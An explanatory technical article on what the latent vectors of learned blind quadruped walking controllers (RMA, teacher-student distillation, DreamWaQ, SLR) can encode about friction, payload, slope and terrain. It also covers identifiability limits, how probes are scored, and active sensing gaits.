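# What adaptive walking controllers encode about terrain, friction and the robot's body

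## What does a walking robot have to infer, and how is it trained to infer it?

A quadruped robot walks by turning motors in its legs, usually three per leg. Its controller is the program that sets these motors many times a second. Engineers long wrote controllers by hand from the equations of motion, and many still do. Since about 2020, they have also done well on rough ground by training a neural network to walk in a physics simulator and then copying it onto the real robot. Many of these networks are blind, meaning they have no camera input. Their inputs are proprioceptive, which means they come from the robot's own body. Sensors in the motors measure joint angles and speeds, and an inertial sensor in the trunk measures tilt and rotation.

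Blind controllers of this kind have crossed mud, snow, rubble and stairs. Many of them contain a history encoder, a network that compresses recent sensor readings and actions (from the last fraction of a second in most designs, two seconds in some) into a short list of numbers. Researchers call this list a latent because nobody assigns a meaning to its entries in advance. The rest of the controller uses the latent as an extra input to adjust the gait.

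Researchers have not settled what the numbers in that list represent for most of these robots. They may represent the slipperiness of the floor, the weight on the robot's back or the height of the last step, or they may equally represent only some blend of these that happens to produce good walking. Engineers need to know which to read the ground's friction off a working controller or to find out why a robot fell.

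### From dry floor to oil

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) tested a simple version of the problem in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation). They poured oil on a plastic sheet, wrapped plastic around the feet of a Unitree A1, a robot of about 12 kilograms, and had it walk across. The robot succeeded in 90% of the runs. In the one run they plot, it begins to slip at around two seconds and its regular motion is disrupted. It then returns to roughly its earlier stepping rhythm, with somewhat more torque at the knee.

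Just before a robot first steps onto oil, its joint angles, joint speeds and trunk tilt are the same as they would be over dry floor. The sensors therefore give the same reading in both cases, but a push that would carry the robot forward on dry floor will make its foot slide on oil. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about terrain. The joints can have similar positions just before a foot meets flat ground, the edge of a stair or an irregular foothold, and each calls for a different response. This problem is called partial observability. The sensors do not measure everything about the state of the robot and its surroundings, so a single reading is not enough to determine the right action.

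The difference shows up a moment later, in the gap between what the controller commanded and what the leg did. RMA uses joint-position control, as do most of the controllers discussed here. The network outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple rule converts the target into torque:

τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

Here q* is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed, and on the A1 the two gains are K_p = 55 and K_d = 0.8. The rule makes each joint act like a damped spring that pulls towards its target. A joint that holds still against a load of 5.5 newton-metres therefore rests 0.1 radian short of its target, and doubling the load doubles the gap. Oil has the opposite effect, because the foot meets little resistance and the same command moves it further than it would on a dry floor. Targets and angles taken together over time therefore carry information about load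 and ground, though either alone reveals little. Kumar and colleagues base their method on this observation.

In principle, a blind robot's history contains everything it could use. Pan and colleagues describe the standard construction, which treats the complete record of readings and actions as the state, making the problem an ordinary, fully observed decision problem again. But the record grows with every step, so a real controller has to compress it, and the compression can keep or lose information about properties such as friction.

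All of RMA's training happens in simulation. On a real A1, the early falls alone would have damaged the hardware. In the first phase, the robot learns to walk by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the network that chooses the actions, called the policy, to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward increases with forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and decreases with penalties for faults such as wasted work, hard footfalls, sliding feet and jerky torques. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

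Simulated physics never quite matches reality, and real floors differ from one another. Engineers handle both problems with domain randomisation, which means drawing the simulator's physical parameters at random so that the policy trains under many different conditions. Kumar and colleagues drew friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5 (rubber on concrete is about 1), payloads from 0 to 6 kilograms, and motor strengths within 10% of the nominal value. They redrew the parameters with a probability of 0.4% at each time step, so conditions lasted 250 steps (2.5 seconds) on average, and the floor often changed suddenly while the robot was walking.

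A policy can learn to walk under all these conditions without being told which one it is in, but it tends to learn a cautious gait that sacrifices performance in all of them to avoid falling. This wastes information, because the simulator has just sampled the friction and could give the policy its value. Quantities that the simulator has but the real robot cannot measure are called privileged information, written e below. The difficulty is using e in training and then doing without it on the robot.

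### RMA, step by step

RMA's privileged information is a list of seventeen numbers. Three describe the mass on the robot and its position, twelve give the strength of each motor, one is the friction coefficient, and one is the local terrain height. To get the terrain height, Kumar and colleagues round the height under each foot to the first decimal place and keep only the largest of the four values, so that the controller does not depend on fast and exact sensing of the ground. The list therefore contains one coarse height and no information about slopes, stair edges or any other shape, which limits what anyone can claim to have found about terrain in a latent of this type.

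Training has two phases. In the first, a small feed-forward network, the privileged encoder E, turns the seventeen numbers into eight. These eight are the privileged latent z, which Kumar and colleagues call the extrinsics vector. The base policy π then receives z together with the robot's current state x and its previous action, and outputs the twelve target angles:

z = E(e)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

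The state x has thirty entries: twelve joint angles, twelve joint speeds, the roll and pitch of the trunk, and four yes-or-no signals for foot contact. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder E and the policy π as if they were one network, and it adjusts both only to increase the reward. The objective has no term for friction or payload, and none that penalises the encoder if e cannot be reconstructed from z.

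Two floors with different friction can therefore have the same z if the same gait suits both, and a parameter that hardly affects the reward can be missing from z altogether. The eight coordinates of z also have no natural meaning, because one could multiply z by any invertible matrix, build the inverse into the first layer of the policy, and get a robot that walks in exactly the same way. There is therefore no reason to expect one of the coordinates to be the friction.

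Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage. Some parameters can vary together with identical effects on the sensors, so no amount of data could separate them, and a compressed latent does not have to. They also argue that the latent does not have to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. This seems right as engineering, but it means that successful walking does not guarantee that the latent z encodes physical quantities. Anyone who wants to know whether it encodes friction has to check.

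The real robot cannot compute z, because it has no e. The second phase therefore trains a replacement, the history encoder φ (the "adaptation module" in RMA), which computes an estimate ẑ from the last fifty states and actions:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−50}, …, a_{t−1})

Fifty steps are half a second. Each step supplies 42 numbers, so φ takes in 2,100 of them and puts out eight. It first condenses every step into 32 features, then slides small filters along the time axis (a one-dimensional convolution) to pick up patterns such as a leg that lags its target for several steps in a row, and finally maps the result to ẑ. The training loss is the squared distance from the privileged latent:

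L_RMA = ‖ẑ − z‖²

The ẑ that minimises squared error is the average of z over all the training conditions that could have produced the same history. While the feet grip, half a second of walking may be compatible with a wide range of friction coefficients, so even the best estimate for that history can be wrong about the floor. The range narrows once a foot slides.

Kumar and colleagues train the encoder φ on walks that use its own estimates. They start φ with random weights, feed its estimates to the base policy in simulation, and record the resulting histories, which are clumsy at first. They pair each history with the true z, which the simulator supplies, then update φ and repeat until it converges. If the base policy walked with the true z instead, the recordings would contain only good walking. On the real robot, imperfect estimates cause stumbles, which would produce histories unlike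 any in that training set, so φ would be least accurate when the robot most needed it. Training φ took 80 million simulated steps and about three hours, with the base policy unchanged throughout.

In this procedure, the estimate affects how the robot walks, and the walk provides the data for the next estimate. φ therefore learns to make estimates from one particular policy's gait, as affected by that policy's own errors. If the policy had stepped more gently, the same floor would have affected the joint readings differently, or possibly not at all.

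On the robot, the two networks run as separate, unsynchronized processes. The base policy computes a new action 100 times a second. The history encoder produces about ten estimates a second, and the policy uses the most recent one, so roughly ten actions in a row share the same ẑ. On the oil, an estimate computed a tenth of a second after the first slip would be based on ten slippery time steps and forty dry ones. Kumar and colleagues report that the delay does no harm in practice because ẑ changes infrequently. In their simulation tests, the complete system walked almost as well as a policy with access to the true z.

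### A student that also copies the action

A year before RMA, *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) used a related method to train a blind controller for ANYmal, a larger quadruped from ETH Zurich. Its terms "teacher" and "student" are still used. The teacher is a policy trained by reinforcement learning with privileged information. The student learns to imitate the teacher using only what the real robot can measure.

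The privileged information here is mostly about the ground. For each foot, it includes the terrain height at nine surrounding points, the direction the surface faces, the contact force, the friction coefficient and whether the foot is touching anything. The rest of the 71 numbers are contact signals for the thighs and shanks and the external force on the trunk. Payload mass and motor strength are not included, so this latent could reflect a load on the robot's back only through another quantity, such as a downward force.

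The teacher's encoder barely compresses its input, turning the 71 numbers into a latent of 64, whereas RMA cuts its list by half, to eight numbers. If a property is missing from RMA's latent, it may have been left out for lack of room. That explanation is much less likely for a property missing from the latent of Lee and colleagues.

Their student reads the last hundred proprioceptive measurements, two seconds' worth, through a temporal convolutional network (again filters that slide along the time axis, spaced so as to cover a long record cheaply). From these it computes its own 64 numbers. Layers copied from the teacher then combine them with the current measurements into an action, which in this controller consists of sixteen numbers that adjust the stepping frequency and foot position of each leg. The loss has two terms:

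L_Lee = ‖a_teacher − a_student‖² + ‖z − ẑ‖²

As in RMA, the training data come from the student's own walking. For each state the student reaches, the teacher computes the action and latent that the student should have produced. This strategy is called dataset aggregation, or DAgger.

RMA's loss penalizes an error of a given size equally in every direction of the latent, including directions to which the policy barely responds. Lee and colleagues add an action term, which further penalizes errors that alter the movement. They also trained a student without the latent term, leaving ẑ free to become anything that produces the teacher's actions. On uniform slopes and under a sideways push, this student did about as well as the one trained with both terms, but it climbed steps less reliably. So the latent term helps, at least on terrain where information has to be kept for a while.

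Their experiments on memory support the same conclusion. They trained students with records of different lengths, from a single measurement (20 milliseconds) to the full two seconds. The length made little difference on a uniform slope, as expected, since the slope affects every reading, but it made a large difference on a single step. Students with a short memory failed most often when the hind legs reached the step, because by then their record no longer included the front foot's collision with it. Under a steady sideways force of 50 newtons for five seconds, the student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than the one with a single measurement. ANYmal's basic stepping frequency in these tests was 1.25 strides per second, so two seconds cover two and a half strides. Half a second, the span that RMA uses on its smaller robot, would cover well under one stride.

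This training method is still in use. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) freezes the policy and trains a convolutional history encoder by imitation on the student's own rollouts, much as in 2020 and 2021. The encoder takes a hundred past observations as input. One history encoder can also serve different robots. The controller in *PolyMorph* (2026) uses a single recurrent encoder, a network that updates a running summary at each step, for robots with different limbs and numbers of motors.

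### What supervises the latent

*SLR* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) divides earlier work into explicit estimation, which fits named physical parameters, and implicit estimation, which fits a latent computed from them. This division is useful, but it leaves out latents that have no privileged target, including the one *SLR* proposes. Classifying latents by the source of their training signal is more informative, because that source determines what remains to be found out about them after training. Researchers usually investigate this with a probe, a small model fitted to predict a known quantity, such as friction, from the internal activity of a trained, frozen network.

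RMA and the controller of Lee and colleagues train a history encoder so that its latent, ẑ, matches the latent z that a teacher computes from privileged information. (Some later versions train the two encoders at the same time, so that each adapts to the other.) Information about friction can be missing from either latent. If a probe can't find it in z, the teacher's training discarded it. If the probe finds it in z but not in ẑ, either the recent motion didn't reveal it or the history encoder didn't extract it. Researchers who want to explain a failure need to probe both latents, because probing ẑ alone doesn't show whether the information was already missing from z.

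Other designs train the network to output named quantities, such as a velocity, a force or a friction coefficient, using correct values from the simulator. Kumar and colleagues built such a system for comparison, with all seventeen entries of e as targets, and it walked worse than RMA. Named outputs can be compared directly with the true values, so they don't need a probe, but the comparison doesn't show whether the policy uses them. Current systems often mix named and unnamed outputs. In *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a single encoder reads ten observations spanning 0.18 seconds and outputs the trunk's velocity, the external force on it, and ten further numbers that the paper describes as having no assigned physical meaning. Those ten numbers are well suited to probing. In a variant, Pan and colleagues' SWAQ, the named quantities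 serve only as training targets and are never inputs to the controller.

DreamWaQ, by Nahrendra, Yu and Myung (2023), in *DreamWaQ*, takes its signal from prediction of the next observation. An encoder reads a short history h of five observations and outputs an estimate of the body's velocity along with a latent, written c here because there is no privileged z for it to imitate. A decoder then uses the encoder's output to predict the next sensor reading. The loss is

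L = ‖ṽ − v‖² + ‖õ_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖² + β · KL(q(c | h) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term compares the estimated velocity ṽ with the simulator's true value, and the second compares the predicted next reading with the actual one. The third comes from the β-variational autoencoder, a standard type of network. It measures how far the distribution of the latent departs from a standard normal distribution, which penalizes information in c, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

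The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "implicit terrain imagination", and Nahrendra and colleagues write that the policy learns to infer the height map and the disturbance force implicitly. Neither quantity appears in this loss. They enter the training through the critic, a second network that estimates future reward, helps to train the policy, and isn't used on the real robot. The loss favors encoding step height or friction in c only if doing so improves the forecast of a reading one control step ahead, which is a fiftieth of a second on their A1. While all the feet have a firm hold, the friction coefficient should hardly change that forecast. DreamWaQ's design therefore doesn't ensure that c encodes either property, and a probe is needed to check whether it does. It may well do so, since the reading just after a foot strikes a stair is hard to predict without some trace of the collision.

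The remaining case is a latent trained only by reward, and clean examples that walk well are hard to find in this literature. Lee and colleagues trained a student network with 0.4 seconds of memory directly by reinforcement learning, with no teacher, and it did not even learn to balance. Kumar and colleagues tried a single policy that took the whole history as input, and got unnatural gaits and poor performance. SLR comes closer. Its encoder compresses ten observations into twenty numbers without any privileged data, and Chen and colleagues report results that match or beat several controllers with privileged training. But SLR trains its encoder on prediction as well as reward. The encoder learns from the critic's errors (the training signal from the policy itself is blocked) and from a model that predicts the next latent from the present latent and action. A second loss pulls this prediction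 towards the latent that actually follows and away from latents at other times.

Finding that a network encodes friction is more informative the less its design prescribes this. If the network has an output trained to estimate friction, finding friction there shows that the training worked. Finding it in a latent that was never trained to represent friction would suggest that walking itself requires this information. That finding would also need more careful checking, because there is no target to compare the latent with, and a latent that merely tracks the robot's speed will correlate with friction if the robot slows down on slippery floors. Pan and colleagues make the related point that good walking does not by itself show whether a policy has retained the relevant information or exploited correlations from its training.

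### What "faithful" can mean

Writers in this field readily say that a controller has detected a slip or perceives the terrain. Such phrases combine claims that need separate evidence. Calling a latent faithful to floor friction may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that friction is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict the friction coefficient better than a constant guess on walks that weren't used to fit it. The oil trial provides slight evidence for this. Kumar and colleagues plot two of the eight entries of ẑ, and both shift when the robot starts to slip and stay shifted while it crosses the patch. They conclude that the module has detected the slip and continues to register a slippery surface. They may be right, but the plot shows only two entries in one run. Knee torque also stayed higher on the oil, so the same plot would result if those entries reflected only the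 changed effort of the legs.

Saying that the decoded value is accurate is a stronger claim than saying that it ranks floors correctly. A probe can rank ten floors perfectly by slipperiness and still place every estimate too close to the middle of the range. Training with squared error tends to cause this when the motion is ambiguous, because it favors the average of the plausible values. The error might not affect the gait at all, but it would affect a route planner's decision about whether a wet ramp is climbable.

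Saying that a controller encodes a property may also mean that the controller acts on it, so that changing this part of the latent, with everything else equal, would change the movement. Decodability does not establish this. A latent of 64 numbers can carry the height of a point beside the left hind foot even if no later layer uses it. Lee and colleagues fitted a decoder to their frozen student, recovered terrain shape and contacts from it, and took this as a strong sign that the policy represents its environment and uses the representation for decisions. The decoder result supports the claim about representation much more directly than the claim about use. Conversely, a controller can act on a false value. An encoder might represent a heavy load as weak motors, since both leave the joints short of their targets, and the policy might still respond with exactly the right amount of extra effort.

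Finally, the claim may be that all this holds under distribution shift, that is, in conditions unlike those in training. ANYmal's simulator contained only rigid ground, and RMA's had a single friction coefficient for the contact between foot and floor. Both robots then walked over mud and vegetation, which such simulators don't model, and their gaits held up remarkably well. It is harder to establish whether the latents kept their meaning, partly because the correct value is unclear. A foot that sinks into mud and sticks has no single friction coefficient to compare with the one a probe reads out.

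## Which hidden properties can walking data reveal?

If a robot's joints and trunk would move in exactly the same way over two different floors, a history encoder that reads only those movements cannot distinguish the floors, whatever its size or training. Some limits on what the latent can encode therefore follow from the physics and the gait, and researchers can work them out before fitting any probes.

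### Identifiability and excitation

A property is identifiable if different values would produce different observable data. For a blind robot, the data are the history h, which depends on the policy as well as the property. Friction is not identifiable while a robot stands still on a level floor, since rubber matting and polished tile would give the same readings, but it becomes identifiable once the robot drags a foot. Engineers say that a motion excites a parameter when the parameter's value measurably affects the motion.

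Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, apply the standard measure of excitation, Fisher information, to a Unitree Go2 quadruped. Let f be a simulator that predicts the next state from the current state, the command and the unknown parameters θ, and suppose the real robot departs from the prediction only by Gaussian noise of variance σ². The information in a walk is then approximately

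F ≈ (1/σ²) Σ_t (∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ

By the Cramér–Rao bound, the covariance of any unbiased estimate of the hidden parameters θ is at least F⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F is computed from derivatives that measure how much the next state changes when a parameter changes slightly, so a parameter that doesn't affect the motion adds nothing to F, however long the robot walks. F also has no inverse when two parameters affect the motion in exactly proportional ways, even if both effects are strong, and more walking of the same kind will not separate them.

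The same idea appears without calculus in the controller from *LLA-MPPI* (Jung, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026). It runs up to 10,000 simulators alongside the robot, each set to a different guess about, say, the friction and the slope. At every step, each simulator predicts the robot's next state, and the controller plans with the one that has predicted best over a recent window. Two simulators that predict the same motion get the same score, so the controller has no basis for choosing between them. For example, Jung and colleagues point out that a box's mass is unobservable while the box is at rest and nothing touches it.

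Identifiability also puts a ceiling on what a probe can achieve. Researchers usually score a probe by its R-squared on held-out data, the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is exact, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative score is worse than that. The best possible prediction from h is the average of the property over everything compatible with h, and it scores

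R²_max = 1 − E[Var(θ | h)] / Var(θ)

where E[Var(θ | h)] is the variance that remains, on average, once one knows h. Apart from sampling luck, no probe on the estimated latent ẑ can beat this, because the history encoder computes ẑ from h alone. The ceiling does not apply to the privileged latent z, which a network computes from the true friction and payload.

### Friction, when the foot holds

In the usual model of dry friction, a foot holds as long as

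‖f_t‖ ≤ μ f_n

where f_t is the force along the ground, f_n the force pressing the foot into it, and μ the friction coefficient. Take a foot that presses down with 50 newtons and pushes backwards with 15. It holds if μ is at least 0.3. While it holds, the floor pushes back with 15 newtons, and it would do so equally if μ were 0.5 or 4. A foot that does not slip therefore shows only that μ is at least as large as the ratio of tangential to normal force in use. Once the foot slides, the tangential force equals μ f_n, and the motion starts to depend on the value of μ.

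Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain*, estimate the friction coefficient μ under HOUND, a quadruped from the Korean institute KAIST. Their method adjusts μ in a physics model until the model reproduces the last half second of measured motion. In that model, the contact force changes with μ only while the foot slides, so the method can't estimate μ from a firm foothold. To handle this, it returns to a default of 0.8 whenever half a second passes without enough slip. They walked the robot back and forth between ground with a measured friction of 1.0 and acrylic boards dusted with boric acid, with a measured friction of 0.19. On the good ground, the estimate stays near the assumed 0.8 instead of the measured 1.0.

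Other legged robots also judge friction by whether a foot slips. *Contact Surface Estimation via Haptic Perception* (2020) describes a robot that rubs the ground with one leg. It starts by assuming a large friction coefficient and lowers it only if the foot slips. According to *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026), legged robots typically infer a loss of traction when their motion is inconsistent with a planted foot staying in place.

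Slip is also an imperfect signal. Kim and colleagues found that a foot can move fast along the ground just after touchdown even where the ground is not slippery. Their estimates were inconsistent until they discarded these readings. A history encoder has to learn from examples to distinguish this motion from slipping on slippery ground.

An idealised case shows what all this means for a probe. Suppose that μ is uniform on RMA's training range of 0.05 to 4.5, which *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* still uses. Suppose also that the gait never needs a force ratio above 0.3, and that the history gives μ exactly when it is below 0.3 and otherwise shows only that it is higher. The total variance of μ is 4.45²/12, or 1.65. About 5.6% of floors lie below 0.3, and for these no variance remains. For the other 94.4%, μ can be anywhere between 0.3 and 4.5, with a variance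 of 4.2²/12, or 1.47. The expected remaining variance is 0.944 × 1.47, or 1.39, and so

R²_max = 1 − 1.39/1.65 ≈ 0.16

An encoder can detect without error whether friction is below 0.3 and still look almost useless by this score. For every floor above that threshold, the estimate with the smallest squared error is 2.4, the middle of the remaining range, even if the robot is standing on concrete with a coefficient of 1. A decoder that returned a distribution over friction instead of a single number could show that friction is above 0.3 but otherwise unknown.

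The figure of 0.16 depends heavily on the assumptions. If training draws friction from 0.1 to 1.5, the ceiling for the same gait rises to 0.37, even though the robot has learned nothing more about the floor. With RMA's friction range, a much more forceful gait that uses ratios up to 1.0 would raise the ceiling to 0.51. On a real robot, noise blurs the threshold and the forces vary from step to step. These complications probably don't change the main conclusion that friction scores from controllers with different gaits or training ranges are not comparable, and that a low score does not by itself show that the encoder is poor.

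### Payload and motor strength

Friction is hard to measure because its effect often vanishes. Payload always has an effect, but weak motors can have nearly the same one. The equation of motion for a legged robot is

M(q) q̈ + b(q, q̇) = τ + Jᵀλ

Here q contains the joint angles and the trunk's position, M describes how mass resists acceleration, b combines gravity and the forces that depend on speed, τ contains the motor torques (zero for the trunk, which no motor drives directly), λ contains the ground forces, and J relates foot movement to joint movement. M and b are proportional to the robot's masses and rotational inertias. If every mass, rotational inertia and motor torque doubles, the equation holds with doubled ground forces and the same acceleration. The friction limit is still met, because it depends only on the ratio between two ground forces.

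On rigid ground, doubling both a robot's mass and its motor strength leaves its motion unchanged. RMA's inputs include no forces or torques, so they would also be unchanged. Such data can reveal the ratio of mass to motor strength, but not either value separately.

A force measurement would supply the missing scale. *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) cites earlier demonstrations that contact forces and motion are enough to estimate the inertial parameters of a whole body, without joint torque data. Most small quadrupeds lack contact force sensors, but *Physically-Consistent Parameter Identification of Robots in Contact* (2024) describes later work on legged robots that assumed full force and torque sensing at the contacts.

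Comparing how a leg moves in the air and on the ground could in principle separate payload from motor strength. A load on the trunk doesn't make the legs heavier, so how far a swinging leg lags behind its target depends on the strength of its motors and hardly on the payload. The lag of a leg on the ground depends on both. However, the legs are light, and sensor noise or joint friction can easily hide a small difference in their lag.

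When the robot is standing still, you can't tell payload from motor strength by how far its joints sag. Each joint of the 12-kilogram A1 sags under load by an amount roughly proportional to total weight divided by motor strength. Suppose the robot sags as it would with 3 kilograms on its back and motors of nominal strength. Any payload p and strength s that satisfy (12 + p)/s = 15 fit equally well. Over RMA's range of motor strengths, 0.9 to 1.1, the payload could be anything from 1.5 to 4.5 kilograms, which is half the range used in training.

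This calculation ignores the weight of the legs and assumes that all motors are equally strong. RMA lists a separate strength for each of the twelve motors, and independent differences would partly average out. However, Kumar and colleagues also vary the gain K_p between 50 and 60 during training. A lower gain makes a joint sag further, as a weaker motor does, and K_p is not among the seventeen privileged numbers.

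The position of a load should be easier to infer than its total weight. A load on the left makes the left legs sag more, and comparing left with right doesn't depend on the overall scale. In the payload test by Jung and colleagues, the simulators differ only in the mass on each side, from 0 to 4 kilograms. Motor strength is the same in all of them, so a heavy load can't be mistaken for weak motors. An accurate estimate in such a test shows that payload can be identified when motor strength is fixed, which is an easier problem than RMA's.

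Engineers who calibrate robot arms have long faced this kind of problem. *A Geometric Method for Base Parameter Analysis in Robot Inertia Identification* (2025) gives the standard definition of a robot's base parameters as the smallest set that can be identified independently under sufficient excitation. Other masses and inertias appear only in combinations. Restricting the motion can leave still more parameters unidentified. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) compared simulated tests of a Cheetah 3 quadruped's leg with the trunk fixed and with it free, and found that the fixed-trunk tests did not excite all the parameters that matter when the trunk is free.

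### Slope and friction

On a slope, gravity pulls a robot's feet along the surface. When the robot stands on an incline of angle α, the overall ratio of tangential to normal force at its feet is tan α, which is 0.18 at 10 degrees and 0.36 at 20. If it stands at 20 degrees without slipping, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.36, which standing on level ground would not show.

Once something slides, though, the effects of slope and friction mix. A block sliding straight downhill accelerates at

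a = g (sin α − μ cos α)

An object sliding down a 10-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.10 accelerates at 0.74 metres per second squared. It accelerates at the same rate down a 15-degree slope with a coefficient of 0.19. An observer who saw only the acceleration could not tell the steeper slope from the more slippery one.

A quadruped has more information than this observer. Its inertial sensor measures the trunk's tilt relative to gravity, and its joint angles show where the feet are relative to the trunk. When several feet are planted on an even incline, the robot can calculate the slope from these measurements and attribute the rest of the sliding to friction. This is harder on broken ground, where the trunk may tilt only because one foot is on a stone.

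Jung and colleagues tested slope and friction together in simulation. A Go2 walked on a fixed incline while friction fell, and 10,000 simulators covered slopes from 0 to 20 degrees and friction from 0.1 to 1.0. The selected simulators tracked both quantities over the episode. The two can therefore be separated during walking, but the test conditions were favourable. The scoring used the robot's full position and velocity, which a blind robot does not measure directly, and the true slope and friction always lay within the simulators' range.

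### Terrain before contact

A blind robot detects terrain through contact. Suppose two courses are identical up to the next footfall, where one has a step and the other is flat. The robot's history is the same on both until a foot or leg makes contact where they differ, so no encoder can distinguish them before then. After three equal stairs, a network trained on regular staircases may well predict a fourth, but this prediction comes from the training terrain and will be wrong at the top of the stairs.

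Foot contact quickly reveals changes in ground height. A foot that lands early has hit higher ground, and one still in the air after its expected landing is above a drop. With two feet planted, joint angles and trunk tilt give the difference in height between the footholds, but not the shape of the ground in between. They also do not give absolute height, since raising the whole floor by ten centimetres would change none of the readings. If the encoder's record is long enough, the controller can use the front feet's contacts to anticipate the ground under the hind feet, as in the step experiments of Lee and colleagues.

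An encoder can fail to represent an upcoming step even if nothing went wrong in its training. This matters when interpreting results such as Pan and colleagues' on a blind Go1, where a probe for the true step edge did worse than guessing the mean. The same limit affects how well a robot walks. The robot running RMA got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials. Kumar and colleagues name sudden drops on the way down as one cause of failure and recommend adding a camera.

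### Walking in order to find out

The gait determines what the history contains, so a robot can learn more by moving differently. Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, trained a Go1 to do this. They wanted friction labels for camera images so that the robot could later judge a surface by its appearance, but found that ordinary walking gave imprecise labels.

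Margolis and colleagues start from a common design in which a network learns to estimate friction from the history while the policy learns to walk using the estimate. The estimation error adjusts the estimator but not the policy, so the policy isn't trained to move in ways that would make friction easier to estimate. They call this passive estimation. In their active version, the policy receives an additional reward that grows as the estimation error shrinks. With this reward, the robot learned to slide one foot along the ground or swipe it vigorously.

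Margolis and colleagues also trained a policy that could not see the friction estimate. It walked less well than the passive policy, but its walking yielded more accurate friction estimates. They suggest that a policy that adapts well avoids slipping on a wider range of floors, and so produces less of the motion that would distinguish them. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the mechanics of friction. If it is right, training could make friction harder to recover by probing latents. RMA's reward, for example, penalises sliding feet, so training may remove evidence about friction from the history as it improves the gait.

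The table compares policies rewarded for estimating friction, terrain roughness or both with the passive policy. A larger torque penalty means greater effort.

| Policy rewarded for estimating | Torque penalty, as a multiple of the passive policy's | Change in friction loss | Change in roughness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 2.6 | −53% | +6% |
| Roughness | 2.5 | −1% | −28% |
| Friction and roughness | 3.5 | −51% | −20% |

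Rewarding the robot for movements that help estimate friction improved its friction estimates but not its roughness estimates, and the reverse also held. If the loss is the squared error used in training, a 53% fall means that the typical friction error shrank by about 31%, a useful improvement but smaller than the drop in loss. These gains came with a torque penalty about two and a half times as large.

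Margolis and colleagues ran a simulated test that closely resembles the idealised friction example. They gave ice, gravel, brick and grass arbitrary friction coefficients of 0.25, 1.17, 2.08 and 3.0, and trained a vision model on labels from each kind of walking. With labels from passive walking, the model recognised ice but could not tell the other three terrains apart, while labels from active walking let it separate all four.

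They also tested the estimates outdoors on grass, pavement, dirt and gravel. For comparison, they measured each surface's friction by dragging a weight made of the robot's foot material across it with a force gauge. The active estimates were much closer to these measurements than the passive ones and ranked the surfaces correctly by slipperiness, but they did not match the measured values exactly.

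*See-Touch-Predict* (Lin, Li and Gao, 2025) measures friction while the robot stands still. In its system, AEOP (Active Exploration and Online Perception), a Go1 stops at an unfamiliar surface and an operator tells it to probe. Standing on three legs, it presses a front foot down with a target force of 15 newtons, rubs it backwards while holding that force, and returns it to the start. A network uses data from the last 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds, to assign the surface to one of 20 friction bins between 0.1 and 1.5, each 0.07 wide. Its inputs include joint torques, which RMA's encoder does not receive. Training uses only records in which the foot touches the ground at least 80% of the time.

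Lin and colleagues tested the probe on real materials with friction from 0.17 to 1.03, including an oiled tablecloth and a foam mat. They plot the errors but give no overall figure. The estimates ranked the materials correctly and were most accurate on slippery ones, but they were systematically too high on rough ones. They suspect that the real motors have more internal damping than the simulated ones. The robot would then need extra torque to drag its foot, and this torque would raise the network's friction estimate. If so, the probing motion makes friction show up clearly in the data, but the estimate still mixes friction with a property of the robot's body.

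The same approach helps estimate the body's own parameters. Sobanbabu and colleagues attached 4.7 kilograms to a Go2 and first fitted its trunk mass, inertia and motor behaviour to recordings of ordinary motion. They then searched for the command sequence that would minimise the trace of F⁻¹, the sum of the lower bounds on the variances of the parameter estimates, and fitted again. These commands made the robot move faster and pronk (leave the ground with all four feet at once) more often. The error in predicted trunk position was 0.87 times that of an uncalibrated model after ordinary motion, and 0.67 times after the chosen commands.

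The ordinary data helped little on a task in which the robot had to follow commanded roll and pitch angles. A policy trained with the first fit had 96% of the uncalibrated policy's error, which Sobanbabu and colleagues attribute to too little excitation of the parameters that govern tilting. The second fit reduced the error to 73%. These are measures of prediction and performance, and two different sets of parameters could in principle score equally well on them.

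### How much history to use

A longer history contains more evidence, but some of it may be out of date. Jung and colleagues measured this trade-off in their simulated slope-and-friction task with noisy sensors. They varied the number of recent steps over which they averaged each simulator's prediction error, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. As this window grew longer, the error in estimated friction fell and then rose. Of the combinations they tried, 25 steps with 257 simulators gave the lowest error.

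With a short window, a few noisy readings can make the wrong simulator look best. Averaging over more steps reduces the effect of noise, but after the friction changes, a long window still contains many steps from the old floor, which bias the estimate toward the old value. The best length depends on how noisy the sensors are and how often conditions change, so 25 steps is not a general recommendation.

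RMA's training has a similar conflict. At its redraw probability of 0.4% per step, about 18% of the 50-step histories span at least one change. For 200-step histories, the share would be about 55%. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, where the probability is 1%, about 40% of the 50-step histories span a change.

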